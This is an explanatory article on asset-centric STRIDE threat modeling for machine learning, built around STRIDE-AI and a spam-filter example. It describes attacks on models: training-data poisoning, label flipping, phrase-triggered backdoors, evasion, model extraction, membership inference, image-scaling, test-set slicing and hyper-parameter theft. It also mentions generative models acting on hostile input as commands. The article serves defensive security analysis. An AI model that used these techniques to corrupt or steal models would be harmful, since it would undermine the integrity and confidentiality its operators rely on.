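# Asset-centric STRIDE for machine learning: datasets, labels, features, weights and endpoints

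## What are STRIDE, threat modeling and machine learning assets?

Threat modeling is a structured way of working out what could go wrong with a system's security and what to do about it. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE, a checklist for this work, at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An asset is anything that needs protection. A machine learning project has assets that a Windows team in 1999 had little reason to think about, such as datasets, their labels, and trained weights (the numbers that training leaves in a model and that determine its output). Asset-centric STRIDE is an attempt to apply the checklist to these assets.

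Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote *The threats to our products* for colleagues who were building Windows, Office and server software. The memo ran in an internal journal, and outsiders could not access it for over a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*.

### Threats and the properties they violate

The memo distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is any potential event, malicious or not, that would harm the system's resources. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) teaches the method with an imaginary company, Fabrikam, which collects accounting files from its sales force over the internet, analyzes them on a central server and produces weekly reports. One threat is that someone might alter the figures between a laptop and the server.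 The vulnerability could be a connection with no integrity check, and the attack could be a person on the same hotel network rewriting a file in transit. A control is whatever Fabrikam puts in place against the threat, such as a digital signature that the server checks before it accepts a file.

The words "malicious or not" matter for machine learning because careless data collection and deliberate sabotage can leave a model with much the same fault.

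Each STRIDE threat violates one security property. Hernan and colleagues supply the pairs, and most of the examples come from their sales system too.

| Threat | Property it violates | What the property means | At Fabrikam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A user or system is what it claims to be | Another company's server poses as Fabrikam's and collects the sales files |
| Tampering | Integrity | Only the right people change data, and only in appropriate ways | A salesperson overwrites a file to hide a suspicious sale |
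| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can do something and later deny it | A salesperson replaces old figures and denies having done so |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Only the intended people can read the data | A competitor obtains the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Availability | The system is ready when people need it | An attacker blocks the collection server on the last day of a quarter |
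| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Users get only the access that someone has explicitly granted them | An attacker makes the collection program run the attacker's own code |

The first row of Microsoft's tables lists "authentication". "Authenticity" came later, and it fits better when the thing in doubt is a data file rather than a person logging in.

The categories overlap. If someone deletes a salesperson's machine from the list of approved systems, the salesperson can no longer register sales, which one could fairly call denial of service. Hernan and colleagues call it tampering and advise readers not to get hung up on the terminology. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* also notes that STRIDE is not a rigorous classification, since a successful elevation of privilege can lead to tampering. The six categories work best as prompts. Two competent analysts can file the same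 problem under different letters without either being wrong, which matters when a table assigns exactly two threats to a dataset.

### STRIDE on a data-flow diagram

Teams usually start applying STRIDE by drawing a data-flow diagram. The diagram has four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), and the data flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust.

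A chart then pairs each kind of element with the threats to look for. Processes get all six. Data stores and data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities get spoofing and repudiation. The analyst goes through the drawing element by element, records a threat wherever one seems possible, chooses a control and repeats these steps until the remaining threats are tolerable. Fabrikam's first sketch has two processes, two data stores and three data flows on the server side, which makes 27 possible threats to check, not counting those for external entities.

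Drawing the system can expose a gap before the questions begin. That first sketch showed data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it, because the customer had not mentioned any readers. Hernan and colleagues treat data that nobody reads as a sign that the diagram is wrong. They also concede that a completed chart does not strictly prove anything, because parts that each resist spoofing may not resist it when combined into a larger system.

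*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) traces the chart to Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of reported software vulnerabilities. Adam Shostack, who was then in charge of threat modeling in Microsoft's development process, does not claim that the chart is universally valid. It concentrates on the flaws for which Microsoft issues updates, and he expects that other organizations might extend or replace it. He makes one exception for data stores that hold logs, which also need a check for repudiation because an attacker may want to delete the record of what happened. The chart therefore summarizes where one company's software tended to break, and it was not made with trained models in mind.

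### What a machine learning project creates

In machine learning, developers collect examples instead of writing the rules that turn an input into an answer. A training algorithm then adjusts a model until its answers fit the examples. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021), the main academic version of asset-centric STRIDE, describes this work as a cycle of stages and lists the data assets that belong to them.

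The team first writes down what the filter has to do and what hardware and software it will run on. In the data management stage, it gathers raw data, here emails from several sources, and cleans them into a consistent dataset. It also has to choose features, the measurable properties of each email that the model will receive, such as the sender's domain or the number of links. Mauri and Damiani include feature selection in their broader stages, whereas *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, makes it a separate stage in a twelve-stage lifecycle.

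Model learning needs labeled data, in this case emails tagged "spam" or "not spam". The team uses a separate labeled set, the validation data, to check the model during training and stop when the error on that set climbs too far. This stage produces a set of trained weights. During model tuning, the team adjusts the hyper-parameters, which control how training proceeds, and may add augmented data, such as altered copies of existing emails or synthetic ones, to make the examples more varied.

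Next, in the deployment stage, users or other programs send real emails to the filter through an inference endpoint, the interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Each verdict the filter returns is an inference. Spammers change their habits, so in the maintenance stage the team monitors the filter and retrains it when necessary. The team keeps held-out test cases for this purpose, which are inputs of special interest to the application, such as an invoice that the filter must never block.

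Assets in STRIDE-AI fall into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. Actors are people and organizations, from data scientists to the outside firms that sell datasets or trained models. Processes are activities such as data ingestion and training. Tools are the software libraries and platforms that the work depends on, and artefacts are by-products of the work, such as design documents.

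ENISA also sorts assets into six groups. Much like STRIDE-AI, it identifies what needs protection, looks at how each asset functions, and derives threats from the ways the asset might fail. Ernesto Damiani, who co-wrote STRIDE-AI, was a member of the working group that supported ENISA's report, so the two inventories do not independently confirm each other.

Sources disagree on how broadly to define "asset". Shostack (2008), in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, reserves the word for things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny you the use of, and he warns against treating every element of the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset. Actors and processes fall well outside that definition. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, include any valuable object that the organization owns, including server racks and routers. Ownership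 is an awkward criterion for machine learning, because a team may train on a public dataset that someone else owns and anyone can edit, and the team still needs to worry about that dataset.

### The common attacks

A few attack names recur throughout the literature. Tidjon and Khomh define most of them, and with the spam filter as the target they come to this:

- Poisoning: the attacker slips false or altered examples into the training data, so that training produces a faulty model.
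- Label flipping: a form of poisoning in which the attacker leaves the emails alone and swaps their labels.
- Backdoor: the attacker interferes with training so that the filter works normally except on chosen inputs, for instance letting through any message with a certain phrase in it.
- Evasion: the attacker rewords a spam message until the deployed filter lets it pass. The model itself does not change.
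- Model extraction, or model stealing: the attacker sends many queries and trains a substitute model on the answers.
- Membership inference: the attacker works out from the filter's answers whether a particular email was in the training data.

The last three require no break-in. Someone with an ordinary account and enough patience can attempt them through the inference endpoint.

### Why training data strains a checklist made for code

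In conventional software, the code determines what the program does, and data mostly passes through it. If someone tampers with a sales record at Fabrikam, that record and any report that uses it will be wrong, but the program still follows the same rules. Tampering with a training record, however, can cause a model to misclassify a different email months later, even though the model shows no sign of intrusion.

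The diagram method handles training data badly. A training set is a data store, so the chart lists three threats for it and six for code. Yet the training set shapes a model's behavior much as source code shapes a program's. Kohnfelder and Garg list running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process as a typical sign of elevation of privilege. Training on a stranger's data is close to that, but an analyst who follows the chart will not find elevation of privilege in the data store row.

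In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its provider. One of their examples is a company that scrapes oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website's database by a conventional method, and the company then trains its models on whatever data the attacker has put there. The company does not run the compromised server and may never have included it in its threat model diagram.

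The guidance then describes eleven threats and gives most of them a "traditional parallel" from ordinary software security, but the parallels fit awkwardly. Marshall and colleagues liken targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. They compare random misclassification to a temporary denial of service. For model stealing, they offer a mixture of tampering and information disclosure and end the entry with a question mark. They class membership inference as a privacy issue, not a security issue, but include it anyway.

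Some of the difficulty may come from poor diagrams rather than from STRIDE, as Shostack argued in a review of the guidance, *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020). A companion Microsoft document describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image that turns a normal scan into an abnormal one, supposedly without special privileges. Shostack replies that the attacker still needs permission to write the altered image back to the clinic's data store. The attack is therefore a familiar kind of tampering, and a sketch of the system would show where it happens. But he also says that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to discover such attacks unless the analysts had special training. He seems right about both, and training would matter because the sketch does not show that a little noise is enough to reverse the result.

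Generative models can be attacked through everyday input as well as training data. Conventional software treats untrusted input as data, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains, but a generative model receives instructions and conversation in a single stream and may act on hostile text as a command.

Mauri and Damiani criticize the 2019 guidance more narrowly, for not defining what the security properties mean for machine learning. STRIDE-AI keeps the six threats and redefines the security property that each one violates.

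### Where an analysis starts

An analyst using STRIDE can begin with assets, the system's layout or attacks. Shostack explains the options with a house. You can list what you want to protect (your family, the jewelry, the photographs), walk around looking at the windows and the tree that is easy to climb, or think about burglars. In asset-centric analysis, the analyst lists the valuables and considers how each could be harmed. Diagram-based analysis begins with the layout, as Microsoft's standard process did when Shostack described it. In attack-centric analysis, as the term applies to machine learning, the analyst takes known attacks such as poisoning and evasion and checks whether each would work on the system. The catalog of eleven threats in the 2019 guidance suits this approach. Microsoft's more recent advice for AI systems is to start with assets, including user safety and users' trust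 in the output, which an analyst could not draw as data stores. STRIDE-AI also starts with assets, but with the more tangible ones that a project's lifecycle produces.

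## How does STRIDE-AI get from an asset to a threat?

STRIDE-AI uses an engineering procedure called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to get from assets to STRIDE threats. In FMEA, a team works out what something is for, how it could fail at that job, and what would follow. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, apply it to each asset in a machine learning project. They then ask which security property a failure would violate, and use that property to identify a STRIDE threat.

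Starting with the asset's purpose lets the analyst separate harmful changes from harmless ones. If a folder of emails is used to train a spam filter, renaming the files is tampering but probably won't change the filter, while swapping a few hundred labels does real damage.

FMEA can also follow the steps of a process instead of a list of assets. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies it this way to self-driving vehicles at Torc Robotics. The paper divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analyzing feedback on the finished model, and pairs the likely failures of each step with known remedies. If a data request is slow, for example, the seasons may change and leave the model with out-of-date training data. A security breach is one possible failure of the step that imports data, alongside delays and incomplete records. The team rates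 each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number, and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), presents the method as an open-source framework that has matured through practical use.

STRIDE-AI's procedure rates only severity, although Mauri and Damiani mention frequency and detectability as other factors an analyst could weigh. Leaving out frequency seems sensible for security work, because a failure rate is informative about a part that wears out but much less so about an attacker who causes a rare failure on purpose.

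### Where FMEA fits in

The FMEA sits inside a five-step threat modeling process that Mauri and Damiani take from earlier security research:

1. Objectives: the team states which security properties the system should have.
2. Survey: it lists the assets, how they connect to each other, and how they connect to outside systems.
3. Decomposition: it selects the assets that matter for the security analysis.
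4. Threat identification: it lists the threats that could keep the system from meeting its objectives.
5. Vulnerability identification: it examines those threats and checks whether known attacks show that the system is vulnerable to them.

STRIDE-AI provides predefined security objectives in the form of six properties, redefined for machine learning. Its lifecycle and six asset groups help analysts survey the system and break it down. Analysts then use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify threats to the selected assets. Known attacks formally enter the analysis only at the end.

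Different people carry out different parts of the FMEA. The owners of each asset category, such as the people responsible for data, list the functions of every asset in it. "Action managers", a title that Mauri and Damiani do not explain, record what each function depends on and which defects could impair it. Security analysts then map the failures to threats. This division of labor suits the method's stated aim of narrowing the gap between security practitioners and AI experts, since a data scientist can describe a dataset's purpose without knowing STRIDE.

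### Functions, dependencies and defects

Suppose the team building the spam filter has hired an outside firm to tag emails as "spam" or "not spam". The tagged emails are the asset, and the owner begins with their functions. Mauri and Damiani provide sixteen prompts for the whole analysis. Those about functions include "What is the primary purpose of this asset?" and "What must the asset not do?" For labeled data in general, they answer that labels make the data usable for supervised training and that a labeled set can help some algorithms work with unlabeled data. The owner of the tagged emails might write that the emails show the training algorithm what spam looks like, that they must not expose customers' private messages, and that no more than one label in a hundred should be wrong.

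Each asset's list of functions must differ from every other asset's list by at least one function. This rule separates assets that look alike. For example, the validation emails carry the same "spam" and "not spam" tags as the training emails and could be stored in the same folder, but they are used to decide when training should stop. Mauri and Damiani warn that altering a single validation item may be enough to cut training short, while a labeled training set fails when an attacker flips "enough" labels. A team that treated both sets as one asset could easily miss this difference in how much tampering each can tolerate.

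The team then works out how the assets depend on each other. The labels are useful only if pre-processing has kept every tag attached to the right email and the raw emails resemble the ones users receive. The trained weights, in turn, depend on the labels. Mauri and Damiani call the resulting set of linked functions a function network, and the team can use it to trace a fault from one asset to another. For example, if the team cleans all its data together before setting some aside for testing, information about the test emails can leak into the training set. The filter will then seem more accurate than it is, even though every email and label in both sets is correct.

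The team then looks for defects that could impair each function, using questions such as "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" and "How could the asset be abused or misused?" Mauri and Damiani tell the team to consult the system's architecture diagram at this step, so an analysis that starts from assets still needs one. In their account, labeled data fails when enough items are missing, enough spurious items are added, or enough labels are reversed. These failures may come from a tired annotator's mistakes or from a deliberate attack.

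Finally, the team describes the effects, first on the asset, then on the whole system and its users. One prompt is "If the asset fails, what will the customer see, feel or experience?" With reversed labels, the immediate effect is a file full of wrong tags. The filter trained on that file then misclassifies spam and ordinary mail, and a customer misses an invoice.

Mauri and Damiani's published tables list functions and failure modes but not effects, because they postponed studying consequences. This is awkward because they link a failure's effects to a STRIDE threat. Two teams could agree that an attacker might reverse some labels, disagree about how badly the filter would suffer, and end up with different threats. The list of defects also depends on what the team can think of. People who have never heard of backdoors are unlikely to list one, however many prompts they read. Mauri and Damiani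 accept that no team can list every failure at first, and they want teams to update the list as they learn more about the system and as new research appears.

### What the six properties mean for a model

Mauri and Damiani had already redefined the six security properties in 2021, and they kept the definitions the following year. In plain words, they are:

| Property | Threat that violates it | Definition in STRIDE-AI |
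|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | Someone can verify that the model generated the output attributed to it |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to information anywhere in the model's lifecycle |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model reveals nothing beyond its input and output |
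| Availability | Denial of service | The model responds to inputs with useful outputs that are clearly different from random noise |
| Authorization | Elevation of privilege | Only authorized parties can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs |

The definition of availability changes the most. Fabrikam's collection server only had to be ready when the sales force needed it. A spam filter can reply to every request within milliseconds and still be unavailable in STRIDE-AI's sense if poisoning has made its verdicts no better than guesses. Poisoning that ruins accuracy is therefore a denial-of-service threat.

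The availability definition contains two tests that can give different answers: whether the model's output differs from random noise and whether it is useful. On an even mix of spam and ordinary mail, a spam filter that is right 60% of the time classifies about 600 of 1,000 emails correctly, while coin tosses would get about 500. Luck would almost never produce a gap that large, so the filter passes the first test, but it makes too many mistakes to be useful in an office. Mauri and Damiani tie availability to the way people use the model and expect outputs to reflect its intended purpose, so usefulness is presumably the deciding test. The team still has to decide how accurate the model must be.

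STRIDE-AI extends integrity to the whole lifecycle and explicitly includes adding information, so slipping new examples into a training set is tampering even if every existing record stays intact. But its definition is narrower in one respect than the one Hernan and colleagues used at Microsoft, because it mentions only unauthorized third parties. Under the Microsoft definition, only the right people could change data, and only in appropriate ways. The annotation firm has permission to edit labels, so if one of its employees reverses some of them out of spite, this doesn't violate STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity on a literal reading, though a sensible team would still call it tampering.

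In STRIDE-AI, authenticity concerns where an output came from more than whether a user or server is genuine. An attacker violates it by inserting a fake "not spam" verdict between the filter and the inbox. Mauri and Damiani add that users should be able to have some trust in the output, including some confidence that it is valid. This blurs origin and correctness, because a badly trained filter's wrong verdicts still come from that filter.

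Non-repudiation similarly shifts from people's actions to the model's output. The company that runs the filter cannot later deny that its model blocked a customer's invoice. But the definition does not cover an annotator who reverses a label and denies it, although this is an ordinary case of repudiation that a log of edits would help to settle.

STRIDE-AI narrows authorization from preventing any access that nobody had granted to controlling who may query the model and receive its answers. Anyone with a paid account may do both, so extracting the model through such an account does not count as elevation of privilege. The definition also leaves out training on a stranger's data, even though this resembles running a stranger's code. An analyst would have to treat it as an integrity problem.

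Confidentiality here covers what leaks through normal use of the model. If a thief copies the training emails from a disk, nothing has leaked through the model, so the analyst has to use the ordinary meaning of confidentiality instead.

Five of the six definitions describe a model or its outputs, and only integrity also covers the information that goes into making one. To apply the others to a dataset, an analyst either asks what the dataset's failure would do to the model trained on it, or uses the conventional meaning. Mauri and Damiani do both. For the tagged emails, the results could look like this:

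| Failure of the tagged emails | Effect | Violated property | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker reverses labels or adds spurious emails | The filter lets the attacker's spam through | Integrity | Tampering |
| So many labels are wrong that the filter learns almost nothing | Its verdicts are close to guesses | Availability | Denial of service |
| Someone posing as the annotation firm sends a file | The team trains on a stranger's labels | Authenticity, in the conventional sense | Spoofing |
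| The filter's answers give away details of a training email | A customer's private message leaks | Confidentiality | Information disclosure |

Mauri and Damiani's published entry for labeled data contains only spoofing and tampering. Information disclosure also appears here because the owner wrote in the function list at the start that the emails must not expose private messages. Mauri and Damiani's answers for labeled data include no such prohibition.

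Mauri and Damiani see a benefit in their approach: any analyst can check which properties a given failure violates. A team that has filled in a table like the one above can do this. The published tables, however, assign properties to each asset as a whole, so a reader cannot tell which failure led to which property. An analyst can still look up an asset in them and skip the FMEA, as they do in their solar power case study.

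### When is a training set confidential?

A model that meets the short definition of confidentiality, taken literally, can still be vulnerable to membership inference, because the attacker needs only the model's inputs and outputs, which the definition allows the model to reveal.

Mauri and Damiani close this gap with a more formal definition. Suppose *F* is the filter trained on *f*, the set of tagged emails, and *F*′ is a new filter trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. They count *f* as confidential if, for any entry *e*, someone observing *F* can infer the same information about *e* as someone observing *F*′. They use the same definition for validation data and augmented data.

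The comparison works because *F*′ never had access to *e*. An observer can still learn from *F*′ because it reflects general patterns. If it blocks nearly every email with forty links, the observer can guess that the annotators would have tagged such an email as spam. Both filters support this guess, so it is not a breach. A breach occurs when *F* allows a better guess about *e* than *F*′ does because *e* was in the training set.

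Mauri and Damiani's example of a model that fails the test is the nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new email the label of the most similar email in the training set. Suppose similarity depends only on the number of links, and the training set has three emails:

- 1 link, not spam
- 4 links, spam
- 10 links, not spam

An observer who sends an email with 4 links gets the answer "spam" because the closest training email is spam with 4 links. If the team replaces that entry with a random one that has 8 links and the label "not spam", the closest match becomes the email with one link, and the answer changes to "not spam". One query is enough to expose the label of the entry the team removed. Some random replacements, such as another spam email with 4 links, would leave the answer unchanged, but the definition has to hold for other replacements too.

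Hosting the deployed model exposes more than queries do. Many models condense their training data into weights, but a nearest-neighbor model looks up the training data each time it classifies something. Mauri and Damiani point out that whoever hosts the model therefore has every training email in full.

### Why exact equality is too strict

The definition doesn't specify how close "the same information" has to be. Mauri and Damiani (2021) describe confidentiality as achievable and cite Cynthia Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006). But if "the same" means exactly the same, no useful model can achieve confidentiality.

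In the worst case, the observer already knows every training email except *e*. Any difference in behavior between *F* and *F*′ then gives the observer some information about *e*. Exact confidentiality would require both filters to behave identically, whichever entry *r* replaces *e*. If training involves chance, each possible filter would have to be as likely to result from one training set as from the other.

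Suppose the team wants this guarantee for every training set it might use. It starts with 1,000 correctly labeled emails, reverses the label on the first, and retrains the filter. Only one entry has changed, so the new filter must behave exactly like the old one. The same is true when the team reverses the second label, because this training set differs from the previous one by a single entry. After 1,000 such changes, every label is wrong, and the filter still behaves exactly as it did at the start.

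The team can reach any other set of 1,000 emails by replacing one entry at a time, so the same argument works for every such set. The filter's behavior therefore cannot depend on its training data, which means that it keeps everyone's emails secret but has learned nothing about spam.

Differential privacy avoids this result by allowing a small difference at each replacement. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *f* and *f*′ be any two training sets that differ in one entry. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *O* of possible results,

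Pr[*M*(*f*) ∈ *O*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*f*′) ∈ *O*].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one entry can affect the chances of any result. When ε is 0, exp(ε) is 1 and the chances must again be exactly equal. When ε is 0.1, replacing one email can make a result at most about 1.105 times as likely.

Small differences add up over many replacements. With ε at 0.1, the limit on the overall change after 1,000 replacements is a factor of exp(100), a 44-digit number, so in practice there is no limit. The filter can therefore learn from its data, behaving very differently after training on correct labels than on reversed ones, and still protect each entry, because no single email makes much difference.

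A promise of differential privacy means very little without a value for ε, because the strength of the protection depends on it. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the training set to two equally likely possibilities, one containing *e* and the other containing a known replacement. If ε is 0.1, seeing the trained filter can raise the attacker's confidence in the right answer from 50% to at most about 52.5%. The maximum is about 73% if ε is 1, and above 99.99% if ε is 10.

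The nearest-neighbor filter fails for every finite ε because it involves no randomness. For the 4-link email, the probability of the answer "spam" is 1 with the original training set and 0 with the changed one, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. One remedy would be to flip each label with probability 1/4 before training. A stored "spam" label would then be three times as likely if the true label was "spam" as if it was "not spam", which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. This protects the label but leaves the number of links exposed. More practical methods usually add noise to the weight updates during training.

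Reversing a quarter of the labels protects them by deliberately introducing a defect the FMEA team has already listed. More noise improves confidentiality but, past some point, reduces availability. Mauri and Damiani's definition contains no ε, so a team that adopts it has to choose a value and decide how much accuracy to give up. The table of properties and threats has no place to record that decision, because it shows only whether an asset needs confidentiality.

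### How severity and vulnerability enter

The FMEA team can give each failure a severity score based on its effects. Security analysts score the threats separately. Mauri and Damiani use DREAD for this in their case study, averaging five ratings from 1 to 10. Because the two groups can easily give the same problem contradictory scores, Mauri and Damiani suggest passing the failure's severity on to the associated threat, for example as a lower bound. If both scores use the same scale, the threat then gets the higher of the two.

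Suppose the FMEA team gives a ruined spam filter a severity of 8. The analysts then consider an attacker who breaks into an encrypted store and reverses the labels. They rate damage at 8, reproducibility at 4, exploitability at 2, affected users at 7 and discoverability at 2, for an average of 4.6. The average is well below the damage rating because the attack is difficult to carry out, but using the FMEA severity as a lower bound raises the threat's score to 8.

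However, the lower bound can give an easy attack the same score as a difficult one. For example, the annotation firm might also keep a copy of the labels in a shared spreadsheet that anyone with the link can edit. If the analysts give that threat 8, 9, 9, 7 and 6, its average is 7.8. The lower bound raises this to 8, the same as the difficult attack, even though the team should deal with the spreadsheet first. Keeping the original DREAD score next to the adjusted one would solve the problem. Mauri and Damiani's case study reports DREAD scores without failure severities, so it doesn't show how the lower bound works in practice.

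In the last of the five steps, a security expert and the system's developers work out what conditions would allow each threat. Mauri and Damiani draw these conditions as threat trees. For tampering with the tagged emails, the expert would ask who can edit the labels, whether the store keeps a history of changes, and how the annotation firm delivers its files. Label flipping is a known attack, and the shared spreadsheet would let an outsider carry it out without stealing a password. If the firm deletes the spreadsheet and the team checks the labels against a clean copy, tampering stays on the list of threats, but an attacker will need a different method.

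## Which threats does the mapping assign to each asset?

A team that doesn't want to run the whole procedure can look up its assets in a published table. In 2021, Mauri and Damiani published one covering seven data assets, with the properties each asset needs, the STRIDE threats that follow and some known attacks. In 2022, they added pre-processed data, six model assets and four artefacts, bringing the total to eighteen. They left the rows for raw data, labeled data and inferences unchanged.

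The mapping assigns denial of service to thirteen of the eighteen assets, tampering to eleven, information disclosure to nine, and spoofing and elevation of privilege to five each. It assigns repudiation only to the deployed model.

A "known attack" may be one that researchers have carried out only in a laboratory, and some of the attacks in the STRIDE-AI tables have weaker support than that. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 distinct threats to machine learning, 55 from academic papers and 38 from two databases of attacks and incidents.

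### Requirements and raw data

The team writes requirements before it has any data. They can be vague or underestimate how serious a leak would be. Mauri and Damiani assign requirements only one threat, denial of service, presumably because a filter built to the wrong requirements is of little use. They know of no direct attack on requirements, but they mention legal liability for defective ones, for example in medical diagnosis.

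Raw data fails when it does not represent the domain, and collecting more of it may not help. For example, a million emails from one bank's staff are a poor sample of the emails students receive. The mapping assigns spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege to raw data. It omits tampering, although in one of the attacks listed beside these threats, an attacker "stealthily modifies raw data" to get the answer he wants from a deployed model.

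The other attack in that row, in which a company releases biased data hoping that its competitors will train on it, provides a partial excuse. STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity forbids changes by unauthorized third parties, and the company is free to do what it likes with its own data, so this isn't tampering by that definition. Mauri and Damiani cite Yeung's 2018 post on a Scientific American blog for this attack but name no company, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has done it. The excuse does not cover the attacker who secretly modifies someone else's data.

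The 2022 tables only partly close the gap. They assign tampering to pre-processed data but not to raw data, so an analyst will find the threat only after the team has cleaned its emails. That may be too late, because cleaning can leave an attacker's edits in place. In their solar power case study, Mauri and Damiani assign integrity to every raw data asset, which contradicts their own general table. The case study is right, and the mapping should assign tampering to raw data.

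### Pre-processed and labeled data

The mapping assigns tampering and denial of service to pre-processed data. Mauri and Damiani's example is the image-scaling attack, in which a picture looks different once a program shrinks it to a particular size. Suppose the spam filter reduces attached pictures from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 100 × 100 by keeping one pixel from each block of a hundred. An attacker who knows which 10,000 pixels the filter keeps can change only those, so that a person opening the attachment sees a holiday photo while the model receives an advertisement.

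The row for pre-processed data leaves out information disclosure, which the row for raw data includes. The omission would make sense only if cleaning removed everything private from the emails. Some teams anonymize their data at this point, but many don't.

The mapping assigns spoofing and tampering to labeled data and lists three attacks in its row. Tampering covers two of them, a backdoor and an attack that assigns random new labels to part of the training set as an invisible watermark the attacker can exploit later. In the third, the append attack, someone adds random samples until no model trained on the set can produce a meaningful answer. Mauri and Damiani state that this attack targets availability, but they don't list availability for labeled data.

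Suppose the team has 1,000 correctly tagged emails, half of them spam, and an attacker adds 9,000 with random tags. About 4,500 of the new tags will be right by chance, so about 5,500 of all 10,000 tags will be correct. A training algorithm may still find the pattern, since random errors partly cancel out, but the signal is much weaker.

The labeled data row omits denial of service, while the rows for validation data and augmented data include it. Damage to any of the three shows up in the trained model, for which the 2022 tables list availability, so that effect can't justify the omission. The difference from augmented data is especially hard to explain, because Mauri and Damiani describe augmented data as labeled data with additional items. If the team adds some synthetic emails to its training set, the set gains denial of service as a threat and loses spoofing. I can see no reason for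 either change. The 2022 tables keep this difference.

Information disclosure is missing too, which is stranger because the formal definition of confidentiality covers labeled, validation and augmented data. None of the three rows for these assets lists that property. Mauri and Damiani's teaching slides, however, treat the theft of training data as a threat. They describe an attacker who listens in on the connection between the sensors and the program that collects their readings, and they give encrypting the traffic as the remedy.

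### Augmented, validation and test data

Augmented data fails when it is no longer consistent with the original data. A program that replaces words with synonyms might remove everything that made an email spam but keep the "spam" label. An attacker can also insert harmful items during augmentation, where Mauri and Damiani expect them to be hard to detect. That seems plausible because reviewers already expect some synthetic emails to look odd.

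The threats to validation data are tampering and denial of service. A single change can cut training short, but only when the validation set is small or the stopping rule is very sensitive. Suppose a spam filter is validated on 20 emails and an attacker relabels one piece of spam as "not spam". Early in training, the filter lets this message through, which counts as correct because of the false label. When the filter later learns to catch the message, the measured error rises by 5 percentage points even though the filter has improved, and a strict stopping rule would end training there. With 2,000 validation emails, the same change moves the error by 0.05 points.

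Mauri and Damiani suggest removing outliers from the validation set, but a typical spam message with the wrong tag may not look like one. For the attack, they cite Paudice and colleagues' work on detecting poisoned training examples, which are a different asset from the validation set. The threat still follows from how early stopping works, whether or not anyone has carried it out.

The mapping assigns tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to held-out test cases. The team summarizes the filter's performance on them as one accuracy figure, which a slicing attack distorts by adding a misleading selection of cases. Suppose the filter gets 10 of 100 test emails wrong, and all 10 are customers' invoices. Its accuracy is 90%. If an attacker adds 900 easy emails that the filter classifies correctly, accuracy rises to 99%, but the filter still blocks the same 10 invoices. Mauri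 and Damiani cite Ameisen's handbook on building machine learning products for this threat, so it too may be a danger they reasoned out rather than an attack someone observed.

They don't explain why test cases need confidentiality, and neither of the failures they list involves a leak. One likely reason to keep test cases confidential is that a supplier who has seen the test emails can build a filter that passes the test but does badly on other emails.

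### Weights and hyper-parameters

Mauri and Damiani divide trained weights, which a team usually thinks of as one file, among three assets: the model parameters, the trained model and the deployed model. They assign information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege to parameters, tampering and denial of service to trained models, and all six threats to deployed models. An analyst who enters the file only as "model parameters" will therefore miss tampering, while entering it only as "trained model" leaves out theft, which falls under information disclosure. It is sensible to combine the two rows.

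The 2021 case study makes the problem worse because it conflicts with the 2022 table. In the case study, Mauri and Damiani treat parameters and hyper-parameters as a single asset and assign it tampering and repudiation. The 2022 table gives both assets the same three threats, which include neither tampering nor repudiation.

For trained models, the known attack is model poisoning, in which someone replaces a legitimate model file with a poisoned one, most likely on a cloud service. Mauri and Damiani cite Orekondy and colleagues' *Prediction Poisoning*, but that paper describes a defence in which a model's owner distorts its outputs to spoil a thief's copy. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) provide better support for the threat in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, a report for an EU research project. They count compromised pre-trained models among the supply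 chain vulnerabilities of machine learning, and they want the integrity of data and models verified whenever anyone exchanges them.

Hyper-parameters get the same threats as parameters. They affect how well a model predicts and therefore what it is worth, so people try to steal them. One such attack targets the hyper-parameter that balances accuracy on the training data against the penalty for a complicated model. Training often minimizes a sum

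*L*(*w*) + λ*R*(*w*),

where *w* stands for the weights, *L* measures the errors on the training data, *R* is the penalty and λ is the hyper-parameter. At the minimum, the slope of the sum is zero. Anyone who knows the weights, the training data and the form of the two terms can therefore solve for λ.

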